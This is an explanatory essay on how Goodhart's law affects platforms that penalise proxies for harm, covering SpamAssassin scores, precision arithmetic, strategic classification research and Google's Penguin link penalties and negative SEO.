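# When platforms penalise proxies for harm: Goodhart's law in ranking, moderation and search

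## What it means to penalise a proxy

Search engines, social networks, video sites and email services try to protect their users from deception, abuse and rigged rankings. They can seldom observe these directly. A search engine has no record of the payment behind a bought link, and a mail provider does not know what a sender intends. Both can observe signs that tend to accompany these harms, so they base their rules on those signs.

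The underlying harm is what the platform wants to prevent. A proxy is an observable sign that stands in for that harm in a rule or a model. A proxy penalty is a demotion, removal, fine or ban that the proxy triggers without any finding of harm. Demotion means showing content to fewer people, or lower in a list, without removing it. A manipulator is someone who causes the underlying harm on purpose and adapts to the rules against it.

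### From sign to penalty

Most people come across proxy penalties in their spam folder. SpamAssassin, a free program that many mail servers run, is easy to follow because its rules are public. As Corbet (2010) explains in *The SAY2K10 bug*, its developers write rules for anything that might indicate spam, such as very large fonts, talk of medication or links to sites that known spammers have registered. Each matching rule adds points to the message, and the program treats the message as spam if the total reaches 5.0.

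Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* lists the points each rule adds. Many rules have four values, and which one applies depends on whether the mail server also uses online blacklists and a Bayesian classifier, which learns from earlier mail. With neither switched on, the greeting "Dear friend" adds 2.683 points and a money-back guarantee adds 2.910. If a small shop sends its customers a letter containing both, the letter scores 5.593 and goes to the spam folder. With both extras on, the same two phrases add 2.577 and 1.232, for a total of 3.809, and the letter arrives unless other rules match.

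The points do not measure whether the shop is cheating anyone. A program sets most of them by searching for the combination that best separates a large body of known spam from legitimate mail. The points summarise a past correlation between phrases and spam, and the penalty depends on that correlation holding for the next letter.

The filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate user or item that the platform penalises, like the shop's letter. A false negative is a harmful user or item that escapes. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. SpamAssassin's developers weighted the scores to give roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages at the threshold of 5.0. *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, a set of accuracy graphs, explains that they aim for a threshold where false positives are much rarer than false negatives,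 because most people consider false positives far more serious. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes 5.0 as "quite aggressive", suitable for a single user, and advises internet providers to choose something like 8.0 or 10.0.

The penalty can be severe even though the spam folder deletes nothing. Corbet, who received about 5,000 spam messages a day, had long since stopped looking through that folder, so a letter misfiled there was "for all practical purposes, simply lost".

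Gmail also penalises the sender based on recipients' spam reports. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts should keep the share reported as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Delivery suffers above 0.1%, and above 0.3% the sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. If every message counts towards the rate, a sender of 5,000 messages reaches 0.3% with fifteen complaints. A high rate hurts the delivery of every kind of message from that sender, so spam reports about a newsletter can keep a password reset out of the inbox.

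### Why platforms rely on proxies

Scale is the most obvious reason platforms penalise proxies for harm. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by the British communications regulator Ofcom, cites a figure from Meta's Oversight Board that Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day by late 2021. If a person spent thirty seconds on each, one day's attempts would fill more than 100,000 eight-hour shifts.

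A platform can also penalise an item before anybody has decided whether it breaks a rule. A classifier, meaning a model that learns from examples people have already sorted, usually gives each item it flags a confidence score. According to Ofcom, some services remove an item automatically when that score is high enough, sometimes within seconds of publication and before almost anyone has viewed it. Other items wait for a human moderator, and some services demote them in the meantime. How much services rely on automatic removal varies a great deal with the type of harm. In the last quarter of 2022, 99% of the posts Pinterest deactivated for spam were deactivated fully automatically, compared with 3% of those it deactivated for self-harm.

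An item may also not show what its poster intended, whether a person or software reviews it. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines 50 posts that carried a label from the social network Bluesky although most of the study's human annotators judged them safe. Some were images, including film stills, album covers and body art that resembled self-harm. Others were replies that the annotators had read without the preceding conversation, so they could not assess tone or intent.

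### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A proxy is useful as long as the link between sign and harm holds. The standard warning about that link comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart kept the wording when he and Hennessy applied it to scoring algorithms in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023).

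The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its more familiar form in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version suits a number that people try to raise, such as an exam result, whereas Goodhart's covers any regularity that an authority relies on, so it applies to penalties as it stands. When a platform notices that spammers share some sign and punishes that sign, the regularity weakens.

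In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together. They write G for what the regulator cares about and M for the metric it acts on. On a platform, G can stand for the harm an account causes and M for its suspicion score, and the platform penalises every account whose M exceeds a threshold c.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. If M = G + noise, selecting for high M also selects for high noise. Suppose that harm and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally spread. An account that scores four points above average is then expected to be only two points above average in harm. Some of the worst-scoring accounts that a penalty hits therefore belong to honest users who happen to show several suspicious signs. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact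 metric, but its size depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the error is normal. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that enormous errors are not especially rare, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. In that case, a platform that started with its most suspicious accounts would tend to reach the less harmful of them first.

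Extremal Goodhart occurs when people rely on a score outside the range in which they checked it. A wind gauge, for example, can read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. Similarly, a platform might learn that ordinary accounts that post often are more likely to be spam, and then ban its most prolific accounts, even though these are train-delay and earthquake-alert services.

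In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the harm. SpamAssassin adds up to 2.739 points to a message's spam score if the date header is missing. If a mail provider filled in missing dates automatically, the penalty would no longer apply, but the spam would still arrive.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. Manipulators learn which sign the platform penalises and stop showing it, while honest users, who have no reason to study the rules, behave as before.

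### Rewards and penalties

Writers on Goodhart's law usually illustrate it with rewards. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. A social network that ranks by engagement similarly treats clicks, replies or viewing time as a proxy for what people value. It promotes whatever scores well, which encourages people to produce whatever attracts clicks. Everybody who reads the feed bears a small share of the harm.

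When a platform penalises a proxy instead of rewarding it, people try to show less of it. A penalty also concentrates the harm from errors, because each false positive means that a particular shop, author or website has lost mail, readers or income. In principle, one can identify the victim and correct the mistake.

The line between the two is not always sharp. Places in a ranking are limited, and Ofcom observes that raising trusted content may indirectly make other material less visible. A single system can also do both. When its network checks are on, SpamAssassin subtracts five points, equal to its default threshold, from mail whose sender holds a certificate from the company Validity. People harmed by a demotion may not know about it, because services publish less about demotion than about removal, but the platform that applied it can identify them.

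### The base rate and precision

The number of such victims a rule creates depends heavily on how common the harm is. In an invented example, a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, and manipulators run 1% of them. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all users or items that are in fact harmful. The platform penalises every account that its rule flags, which includes 90% of the manipulators and 2% of the honest accounts. It penalises 9,000 manipulators and 19,800 of the 990,000 honest users, so even a rule that sounds accurate can punish more than two honest users for every manipulator. The rule's precision, the share of penalised users or items that are in fact harmful, is 9,000 out of 28,800, or about 31%.

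In general, with base rate b, a share t of manipulators caught and a share f of honest users flagged,

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

If half of all accounts belonged to manipulators, the same rule would reach a precision of about 98%. This is one reason why success with spam filters is a poor guide to other kinds of enforcement. A mailbox that gets 5,000 spam messages a day probably gets far more spam than legitimate mail. At a base rate of 1%, a rule must wrongly penalise very few honest users to reach a similar precision. With SpamAssassin's design figure of one false positive in 2,500, the invented platform would wrongly penalise 396 people, and precision would be about 96%.

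Suppose the manipulators then adapt, so that the original rule catches only 30% of them. The platform tightens the rule until it catches 60%, but the tighter rule also flags 8% of honest accounts.

| Stage | Manipulators penalised | Manipulators missed | Honest users penalised | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule at launch | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | about 31% |
| Manipulators adapt | 3,000 | 7,000 | 19,800 | about 13% |
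| Platform tightens the rule | 6,000 | 4,000 | 79,200 | about 7% |

When the manipulators adapt, the number of honest users penalised stays the same, and precision falls only because many manipulators have left the flagged group. When the platform then tightens the rule, it catches 3,000 more manipulators but penalises another 59,400 honest users, and it still catches fewer manipulators than it did at launch.

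A system can also have high precision while missing most harmful posts. Platforms typically estimate precision by having experts audit a random sample of their enforcement decisions, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta. Such a sample contains nothing that the platform failed to act on. In a random set of posts in the *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* study, annotators found 27 harmful posts. Bluesky had labelled 6 of them and no other posts, so its precision was 100% even though it had missed 21 harmful posts.

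### Ordinary error and Goodhart failure

The 19,800 wrong penalties at launch are ordinary classification error, because they occur before anyone has reacted to the rule. A Goodhart failure is error that the penalty itself makes worse, such as the 6,000 manipulators who adapt to escape it and the 59,400 extra honest users whom the platform wrongly penalises in response. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the error would exist if the platform recorded the sign but didn't act on it.

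A SpamAssassin failure on 1 January 2010 is a clear example of ordinary error. Some spammers had dated their messages far in the future, almost certainly to put them at the top of mailboxes sorted by date, and years earlier a developer had written a rule against any date from 2010 onwards. Legitimate mail with such a date was rare at the time, so the rule was given a high score. On New Year's Day all current mail began to match it. *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (O'Shea, 2010) warned users that the rule was adding up to 3.6 points. Corbet, who put the maximum at 3.5, calculated that the spam threshold had in effect dropped from 5.0 to as low as 1.5. Legitimate mail went to the spam folder although no spammer had changed anything. If the spammers had instead read the public rule and gone back to ordinary dates, it would have caught less spam while posing the same danger to legitimate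 mail, which would have been a Goodhart failure.

Hennessy and Goodhart make the same distinction algebraically. They split a scoring model's error into a part that remains when nobody manipulates the data and a part that appears only when people do, which they attribute to Goodhart bias. The four variants do not fit this distinction neatly. Regressional Goodhart is, despite its name, ordinary error, because the noise is there from the start. Adversarial Goodhart is a Goodhart failure whenever the manipulators are responding to the penalty, and causal Goodhart is one whenever the platform's enforcement breaks the link between proxy and harm. Extremal Goodhart can be either, since a platform may misjudge unusual accounts on the first day or may drive people into unusual behaviour later.

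The two kinds of error also need different evidence. An audit on a single date can show that a rule penalises honest users. Showing that the penalty made things worse requires figures from before and after it, or a comparison with accounts it did not affect.

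## How honest users and manipulators respond to a penalty

A penalised sign may be easy for some people to hide and hard for others, and this difference determines whom the rule still catches once people have adjusted to it. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, which means sorting people by features they can change to get a better result.

### The platform moves first

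*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the standard model with an example from school admissions. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well, so the number of books seems a useful basis for admission. But once parents know that it counts, they can buy many books and leave them unread.

The model is a game with two moves. The platform first publishes a rule f, which gives +1 to features it accepts and −1 to features it rejects. A user with features x then chooses which features to show:

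Δ(x) = argmax over y of [f(y) − c(x, y)]

Here y stands for any features the user could show instead, c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y, and argmax picks the y that makes the bracket largest. Δ(x) is therefore what the platform sees. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to a user, so a rejected user switches to the lowest-cost acceptable y only if that cost is less than 2. Users the rule already accepts change nothing. The platform knows that users will respond this way and wants to classify as many of them as possible correctly by their original features.

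For a penalty it is simpler to count the loss directly. Let s be the strength of an account's signal, k the threshold above which the platform applies the penalty, L the value that the penalty takes away, and a the cost of lowering the signal by one unit. The owner lowers the signal to k if

a(s − k) < L

and otherwise leaves it alone and bears the penalty.

### When only honest users are left to penalise

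Suppose every account with a signal above 5 loses 10 units of value as a penalty. A manipulator has a signal of 12 and loses 1 unit of value for each point they remove. Getting down to 5 means losing 7 units, which is less than the penalty, so the manipulator lowers the signal. An honest user has a signal of 8 but loses 5 units for each point they remove. Getting down to 5 would mean losing 15 units, so the honest user stays at 8 and accepts the penalty. If all the accounts that start above 5 are of these two kinds, the platform penalises only honest users. If the two kinds of user swapped their losses per point, it would penalise only manipulators.

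| Who can hide the sign cheaply | User | Units above threshold | Cost per unit | Cost of escaping | Outcome |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Manipulators | Manipulator | 7 | 1 | 7 | escapes |
| Manipulators | Honest user | 3 | 5 | 15 | bears the penalty |
| Honest users | Manipulator | 7 | 5 | 35 | bears the penalty |
| Honest users | Honest user | 3 | 1 | 3 | escapes |

The inversion occurs when hiding the sign is less of a burden than the penalty for manipulators, but at least as much of a burden as the penalty for honest users. Because the manipulator has 7 units to remove and the honest user has only 3, the manipulator's burden per unit must be less than three-sevenths of the honest user's.

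A harsher penalty does not help. If the loss is 20, the honest user pays 15 to escape it and the manipulator still pays 7. The platform then penalises nobody, and the honest user has spent more than twice as much. If the loss is only 5, changing is not worthwhile for either of them, so the platform at least penalises the manipulator.

Whether honest users or manipulators find a penalty harder to avoid depends on which sign of harm the platform penalises. If it penalises frequent posting, an earthquake-alert account cannot post less often without failing its followers, whereas a spammer can spread the same posts over several accounts. A penalty on links to malware is harder for spammers to avoid, because removing the link defeats the purpose of the message.

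Hardt and colleagues built this second kind of cost into an experiment with 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They assumed that spammers lose revenue by removing links or phone numbers, and that changing the number of words costs a tenth as much. In simulations, their rule beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But the experiment did not test how real spammers would respond, and the model gave honest reviewers the same costs as spammers. Half of the reviews were spam, compared with 1% of accounts in the earlier example of a million accounts.

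### What a stricter rule costs

The platform in the invented example could also lower its threshold from 5 to 2. The manipulator would then lose 10 by removing the 10 units needed to avoid the penalty, which is no longer worth it, so the penalty works again. But the honest user at 8 would still be penalised, and an honest user at 4, whom the old threshold spared, would now lose 10 whether they accepted the penalty or avoided it.

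The algorithm that Hardt and colleagues propose relies on the same idea, setting the threshold according to how far people would find it worthwhile to move. If the cost of a move is the cost of the new features minus the cost of the old ones, the algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time.

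This accuracy burdens the people the rule is supposed to accept. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost a qualified person would have to incur for the rule to accept them, whether or not they incur it. On a platform, the qualified people are the honest users. For the honest user at 8, lowering the threshold from 5 to 2 doubles the cost of escaping the penalty, from 15 to 30.

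Milli and colleagues first reduce every rule to a threshold on the probability that a person with given features is qualified. People must reach the threshold to be accepted, so a higher one is stricter. If nobody adapted, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5. When people do adapt, accuracy peaks at 0.5 or above, while the social burden never falls as the threshold rises. Any gain in accuracy over the 0.5 rule therefore increases the burden on qualified people. Milli and colleagues conclude that an institution should usually choose a threshold between 0.5 and the most accurate one.

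The burden can also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues prove that a stricter threshold widens the gap in burden between two groups if qualified members of one group look less qualified, or if they find it harder to make the same change. They illustrate this with 301,536 real American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Milli and colleagues assumed a range of values for how hard it is to raise a score by one point, and raising the threshold widened the gap at every value they tried.

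*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) comes closest to proving the inversion. In its model, members of group A can change their features more easily than members of group B. The institution knows how hard such changes are for each group but must publish one rule for everybody. With any threshold it could sensibly choose, its only errors are accepting some unqualified members of A and rejecting some qualified members of B.

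Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that anyone with a true score of at least 0.4 is qualified, and that members of A will raise their score by up to 0.5 to be accepted, and members of B by up to 0.25. A threshold of 0.9 sorts group A perfectly but rejects members of B with true scores between 0.4 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.65 sorts group B perfectly but accepts members of A with true scores as low as 0.15. At 0.8 the institution makes both mistakes, but over narrower ranges of scores. Hu and colleagues have social groups in mind, such as pupils who can and cannot afford test preparation, and each group contains qualified and unqualified people. The theorem applies to manipulators only insofar as they are the ones who can raise their scores more easily.

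Hu and colleagues find cases where subsidising the group with high costs leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the institution, which chooses a new rule once the costs have changed. But *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) finds that a large enough subsidy narrows the gap between groups if it lowers the cost of real improvement and leaves the cost of manipulation unchanged.

### Gaming and improvement

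That result depends on being able to tell improvement from manipulation. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference by what happens to the true quality Y that the rule is trying to predict. Gaming changes the prediction but not Y, whereas improvement changes both. They measure the improvement that a rule f encourages as

I(f) = average Y after people adapt − average Y before

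Their example is an employer who favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get hired also improve. If good programmers merely happen to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without improving.

A platform that penalises very frequent posting faces the same uncertainty. If the harm comes from flooding people's feeds, an account that slows down becomes less harmful. If frequent posting is only a by-product of software that publishes scams, the operator can add pauses and keep publishing them. Either explanation could account for past records in which frequent posters are more often harmful.

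Miller and colleagues prove that any method that can always find a rule that makes people improve, or establish that none exists, must already contain causal knowledge, for example from an experiment. Suppose two features, such as contributions and skill, are linked, and the costs are set so that people can change only their contributions. If the method finds a rule that raises skill, contributions must influence skill. If it establishes that no such rule exists, skill must influence contributions. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every link, which observational data alone cannot generally do.

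Miller and colleagues do not claim that causal knowledge is out of reach. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) likewise takes their result to mean that a designer has to make some assumptions about what causes what. A platform also need not penalise only causes. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a rule based purely on a symptom still encourages improvement, because people find it easier to change the cause along with the symptom than to change the symptom alone.

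### Content that adapts to a filter or a ranking

On a social network, the feature that people change is often the wording of a post. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, model users who bend their posts towards a harmful trend to gain visibility. A user who means to say x publishes the version z that maximises

(z·e if the filter allows z, otherwise 0) − c‖z − x‖²

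The term z·e measures how closely the post follows the trend e, and the last term is the user's loss when the post departs from what they meant. Ahmadi and colleagues define social distortion as the squared distance between the intended post and the published one.

In this model a filter can reduce distortion. Suppose a user at 0 on a one-dimensional scale wants to move 1 unit towards the trend, but the filter blocks everything beyond 0.6. The user stops at 0.6, and distortion falls from 1 to 0.36. To affect many users this way, the boundary must run through a region with many posts, so the filter also removes more of them. When Ahmadi and colleagues made the filter more lenient in simulations, the share of content that stayed up rose steadily, while the reduction in distortion first grew and then shrank. Finding the best compromise is NP-hard, so they approximate it. Their experiments use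 only synthetic data, with 500 posts in the main set-up.

The measure omits the users most affected by false positives, who are honest authors whose harmless posts are blocked. It counts distortion only when the filter would have allowed the original post, and treats any rewriting of a blocked post as beneficial. If an honest author rewords a harmless post because the filter would wrongly block it, the measured distortion is therefore zero. The model also has no independent record of which posts are harmful.

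*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when authors keep adapting to a system that ranks their documents. It covers six domains, including retail, news and debate, with 20 search queries in each and 5 to 10 documents per query. In every round, a language model ranks the documents, and a statistical model then picks the five of 25 features that best distinguish the top 10%. A second language model rewrites about 29% of the other documents to resemble the top 10% in those features, and a third judges quality at intervals. The whole simulation runs five times, each for 20 rounds with the same ranking model throughout.

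Gao and colleagues measured the correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its judged quality. The correlation fell in all six domains, by an average of 0.068, with the smallest drop in books (0.018) and the largest in web search (0.107). They repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen targets to check whether rewriting alone caused the drop.

| Domain | Change in correlation, rewriting towards winners | Change in correlation, rewriting towards random targets |
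|---|---:|---:|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The comparison suggests that adapting to the ranking caused most of the decline, though the correlation was weak to begin with. In news, it fell from 0.164 to 0.060. The winning features became a less useful guide to quality, as Goodhart's law predicts, but the documents did not generally get worse, and in retail their average quality rose. The simulation concerns a reward, not a penalty, and every author in it uses the same rewriting tool, so it cannot show what happens when hiding a sign is easier for manipulators than for honest users.

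### How adaptation spoils the data for the next rule

Platforms train new models on records of how people behaved under the old ones. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows how this can mislead platforms, using the example of a viewer who likes horror films and a few comedies. If the viewer clicks on everything they like, the service concludes that they will watch anything and fills half the feed with comedies, most of which they dislike. The viewer therefore ignores even the comedies they like and gets a feed of horror films. The service benefits too, because the viewer now clicks more often.

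The service then considers showing less toxic content, a label that covers many of the horror films this viewer likes. Its records contain no clicks on comedies, so it predicts that the change will reduce clicks. In fact, the viewer would start clicking on comedies, and total clicks would rise. Cen and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but not that they are common. They do cite a laboratory experiment which found that over half of users consciously adapt their behaviour to online platforms.

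A penalty can distort the records in the same way. In the invented example with a threshold of 5, the manipulators end up at 5 and the honest users remain at 8. If the platform trains a model on these accounts, even with accurate labels, the model will learn that a high signal indicates honesty. The platform might then drop the penalty as useless, and the manipulators could go back to 12. If the platform instead labels every penalised account as harmful, the new model will learn to recognise honest users and flag more of them. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) places strategic classification within performative prediction, a broader class of problems in which using a model changes the data it has to predict.

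### Where the models are unrealistic

Most of this work assumes that users know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points this out and models users who have to estimate the rule from examples. Few platforms publish their rules as fully as SpamAssassin does, but people learn about them over time. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

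Honest users have little reason to study the rules, and those who do not know about a penalty cannot try to avoid it, so ignorance has the same effect as the penalty being very hard to avoid. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about university admissions, where poorer applicants know less about what selective colleges want. Assuming that everyone knows the rule may therefore make the inversion look rarer than it is.

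The models also assume that people correctly weigh what they gain and lose by changing their behaviour. Milli and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, although Miller and colleagues' theorem requires only that people respond approximately well. The platform usually needs to know what its users lose by making each change. It can perhaps estimate what a spammer loses by removing a link, but it has little means of knowing what an honest person loses by writing differently or posting less.

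Finally, these models give each person one set of features and no way to start again. A manipulator who can replace a banned account for 2 units loses only 2 from a ban, not 10, so they will not give up 7 to avoid it. The platform will then record many correct bans while the abuse continues from new accounts. The models also don't let anyone change another person's features, so they leave out planted signals, which are proxies that a third party creates to get somebody else penalised.

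## Paid links: Google's link spam penalties

Website owners do not control which other sites link to theirs. In April 2012 Google nevertheless began demoting whole sites over suspicious incoming links, so a rival could harm a site by planting such links. In 2016 Google moved towards ignoring these links instead, so we can compare two ways of treating the same proxy.

### Why people buy links

Early search engines such as AltaVista, launched in 1995, mainly compared the words in a query with the words on a page. As Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, recount, website owners responded by stuffing their pages with keywords and hiding extra text in them. Matching words then became a poor guide to relevance. In the late 1990s Google turned to links. Its PageRank algorithm gives every page an importance score that depends on how many pages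 link to it and how important those pages are. The usual formula is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum covers every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on q, N is the total number of pages, and d is a constant, typically 0.85. With d at 0.85, a page with ten links passes on 8.5% of its score through each link. Because the scores depend on one another, a computer recalculates them until they settle. A page's score is the same for every query, and the search engine combines it with a comparison of the words in the query and the page.

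Links looked harder to fake than keywords because they were on other people's pages, and they were a reasonable proxy for quality as long as people linked to pages they found useful. But a high position in the results brings customers, and under this formula one link from an important page can count for more than thousands from obscure ones. Owners of important pages could therefore sell links. Other people made links in bulk. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) describes spammers who post them in apparently innocent comments on blogs, wikis and message boards.

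Google's spam policies prohibit giving money, goods or free products in exchange for links meant to raise a site's ranking. Google lets people buy links as advertising if the page's code marks them "nofollow" or "sponsored" so that they earn no ranking credit. Whether a link breaks the rules therefore depends on its purpose, which Google has to infer from patterns such as the same footer link appearing on many unrelated sites.

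Outsiders could also change a page's ranking without its owner's help. In a "Google bomb", many people link to one page using the same phrase, so that the page ranks highly in searches for that phrase. The survey's examples include a Google Images search for "idiot" that returned pictures of Donald Trump.

### The Penguin update of April 2012

Google's Penguin update lowered the ranking of sites that Google believed were breaking its quality guidelines, for instance through keyword stuffing or link schemes. Google (2012) expected it to change the results of about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish queries enough that an ordinary user might notice. Google did not disclose which signals the update used, so that nobody could game them.

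One example Google published was a page of text that software had rewritten until it made no sense, with links to unrelated sites. Anyone who reads such a page can see the abuse. But when Google demotes a site because of its incoming links, the suspicious material is on somebody else's site, and the demoted site may look normal.

Two features of Penguin increased the harm from a wrong penalty. It affected the ranking of the whole site, and it worked from a list of sites that Google refreshed only periodically. A site whose owner had cleaned it up therefore stayed demoted until the next refresh, as Google later explained in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (Illyes, 2016). Google's staff could also impose a manual action, a penalty applied after human review, and notify the owner of "unnatural links".

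### How the penalty reached the wrong sites

If a search engine penalises sites for spam links instead of ignoring the links, people can harm a competitor by pointing spam links at its site. A thousand forum comments look the same whether the site's owner or a rival paid for them. People who work in search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of improving a site's ranking, call this sabotage negative SEO. It is a Goodhart failure because the penalty itself invites the sabotage.

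*Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025) proposes a way to spot such attacks. The analytics company Ahrefs scores websites' authority from 0 to 100, and the paper expects most of a victim's links to come from low-scoring sites. A business that bought cheap links for itself would have the same profile, however, so this method can identify bad links but not who ordered them.

Owners could also suffer for a contractor's work. Many businesses hire SEO firms, and a later owner or manager may not know about the links the firm built. A commenter on Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (2012) wrote that their site had fallen that April because of mistakes made many years before. These cases are less clear-cut than sabotage because the old links may have lifted the site above better ones. Removing that advantage is fair to competitors, but pushing the site below where it would have ranked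 without the links is harder to justify if the present owner did not know about them.

### How often sabotage succeeds

Google has admitted since at least 2007 that a competitor might be able to harm a site. It used to say on its help page that there was "almost nothing a competitor can do". Schwartz (2012), in *Google's New Stance On Negative SEO*, reported that by about 14 March 2012 Google had replaced this with the assurance that it "works hard to prevent" such harm. The change came before Penguin, so it does not show that Penguin made sabotage easier.

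In June 2013, Matt Cutts, the head of Google's webspam team, considered negative SEO easier than it had been in 2007 but still very rare, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts* (2013). At a conference covered in Goodwin's *Google's Gary Illyes on Real-Time Penguin, Negative SEO & Disavows*, Illyes, also of Google, said that he had looked at hundreds of supposed cases and that sabotage was not the real cause in any of them. He said the usual cause was an algorithm update or a fault in the site itself.

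Many practitioners disagreed. In April 2012, members of a forum attacked the site of Dan Thies, a well-known SEO consultant, to prove that sabotage worked, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *The Negative SEO Debate Sparks Up Again* (2012). Two years later, an administrator of another forum said that Google's updates had made sabotage "much easier". Search Engine Roundtable's *SEOs: Negative SEO On Google Much Easier Now* (2014) reports that most of the SEO practitioners who replied agreed. The most specific complaint came from a website manager who commented under Google's disavow announcement. He wrote that the site's owner had always refused to build links, but that somebody had pointed 1,000 spam links at four of its pages. He said the site's daily visitors fell from 80,000 to 40,000 when Google released Penguin.

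The timing makes a Penguin demotion plausible in that case, but the manager could not see which links Google had counted or rule out another cause. Illyes could see more, but outsiders cannot check his cases, and Google has an interest in discouraging both attacks and complaints. For a convincing test, researchers would point spam links at randomly chosen sites and compare their rankings with those of similar sites that received none. Without such a test, "very rare" is Google's own estimate, and the anecdotes show at most that some attacks may have worked.

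### The disavow tool

On 16 October 2012 Google began letting site owners ask it to ignore particular links to their sites. The owner uploads a text file in which each line gives either one web address or "domain:" followed by the name of an entire site. Google told owners to get as many bad links as possible taken down first and to use the file only for the rest. Its sample file included notes on when the owner had contacted a linking site and whether anyone had replied.

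The disavow tool offered victims a way out, but they had to find the links, guess which ones Google distrusted and ask strangers to remove them. SEO Book's *Google Disavow Tool* asked why Google did not simply discount the links it already considered bad, and pointed out that submitting a list could look like a confession. One commenter under Google's announcement refused to police links for Google. Another feared that spammers would now build links freely and disavow the most blatant ones later. Disavowing links is easier for spammers than for victims of an attack, because spammers can keep a list of the links they buy.

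Google said it designed the disavow tool for people who had hired a bad SEO firm or made their own mistakes, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Negative SEO Is Not Why Google Made Disavow Link Tool*. Worry about sabotage led many other site owners to check their links too. The US Small Business Administration, in *How to Protect Your Small Business from a Negative SEO Attack*, advises small firms to monitor their incoming links for sudden increases and to hire an SEO expert.

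Google's current instructions, *Disavow links to your site*, are narrower. They recommend the tool only for site owners with a considerable number of bad links that have caused a manual action or probably will. Google warns that disavowing the wrong links can harm the site's ranking.

### From demotion to neutralising

On 23 September 2016 Google began to refresh Penguin's data continuously, so a site could recover soon after Google next visited its pages. Illyes also announced that Penguin now "devalues spam by adjusting ranking based on spam signals" and no longer affects the ranking of the whole site. This approach is called neutralising, because the search engine ignores a suspicious signal without punishing the site that carries it.

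Google followed with link spam updates in July 2021 and December 2022. It now relies on SpamBrain, an AI system that detects spam. According to Google's guidance on spam updates, a link spam update removes the effect of spam links, and a site cannot regain any benefit it once got from them.

To illustrate the effect of neutralising spam links, suppose a site has 60 points of ranking strength from its content and genuine links, and a batch of spam links adds 30 if Google misses them.

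| What Google does | Site's strength | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misses the links | 90 | +30 |
| Detects them and demotes the site | 20 | −40 |
| Detects them and ignores them | 60 | 0 |

The figures are the same whether the owner bought the links or a rival planted them. Suppose that the batch costs the equivalent of 3 points and that Google detects it with probability q. An owner who buys it gains, on average,

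- 30(1 − q) − 40q − 3 if Google demotes
- 30(1 − q) − 3 if Google neutralises

A rival who values each point the victim loses as much as a point of their own gains

- 40q − 30(1 − q) − 3 if Google demotes
- −30(1 − q) − 3 if Google neutralises

Under demotion, buying links is profitable as long as q is below about 39%, and planting them is profitable once q exceeds about 47%. Better detection therefore deters buyers and helps saboteurs. Saboteurs also want Google to notice the links and can order the crudest ones available, which pushes q towards 100%, while buyers try to keep it low.

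If Google's policy is to neutralise spam links, a rival never gains by planting them. At best the rival wastes the 3 points, and if Google misses the links, they help the victim. Illyes made the same point about unwanted pornographic links, saying that the worst they could do was make a site rank better.

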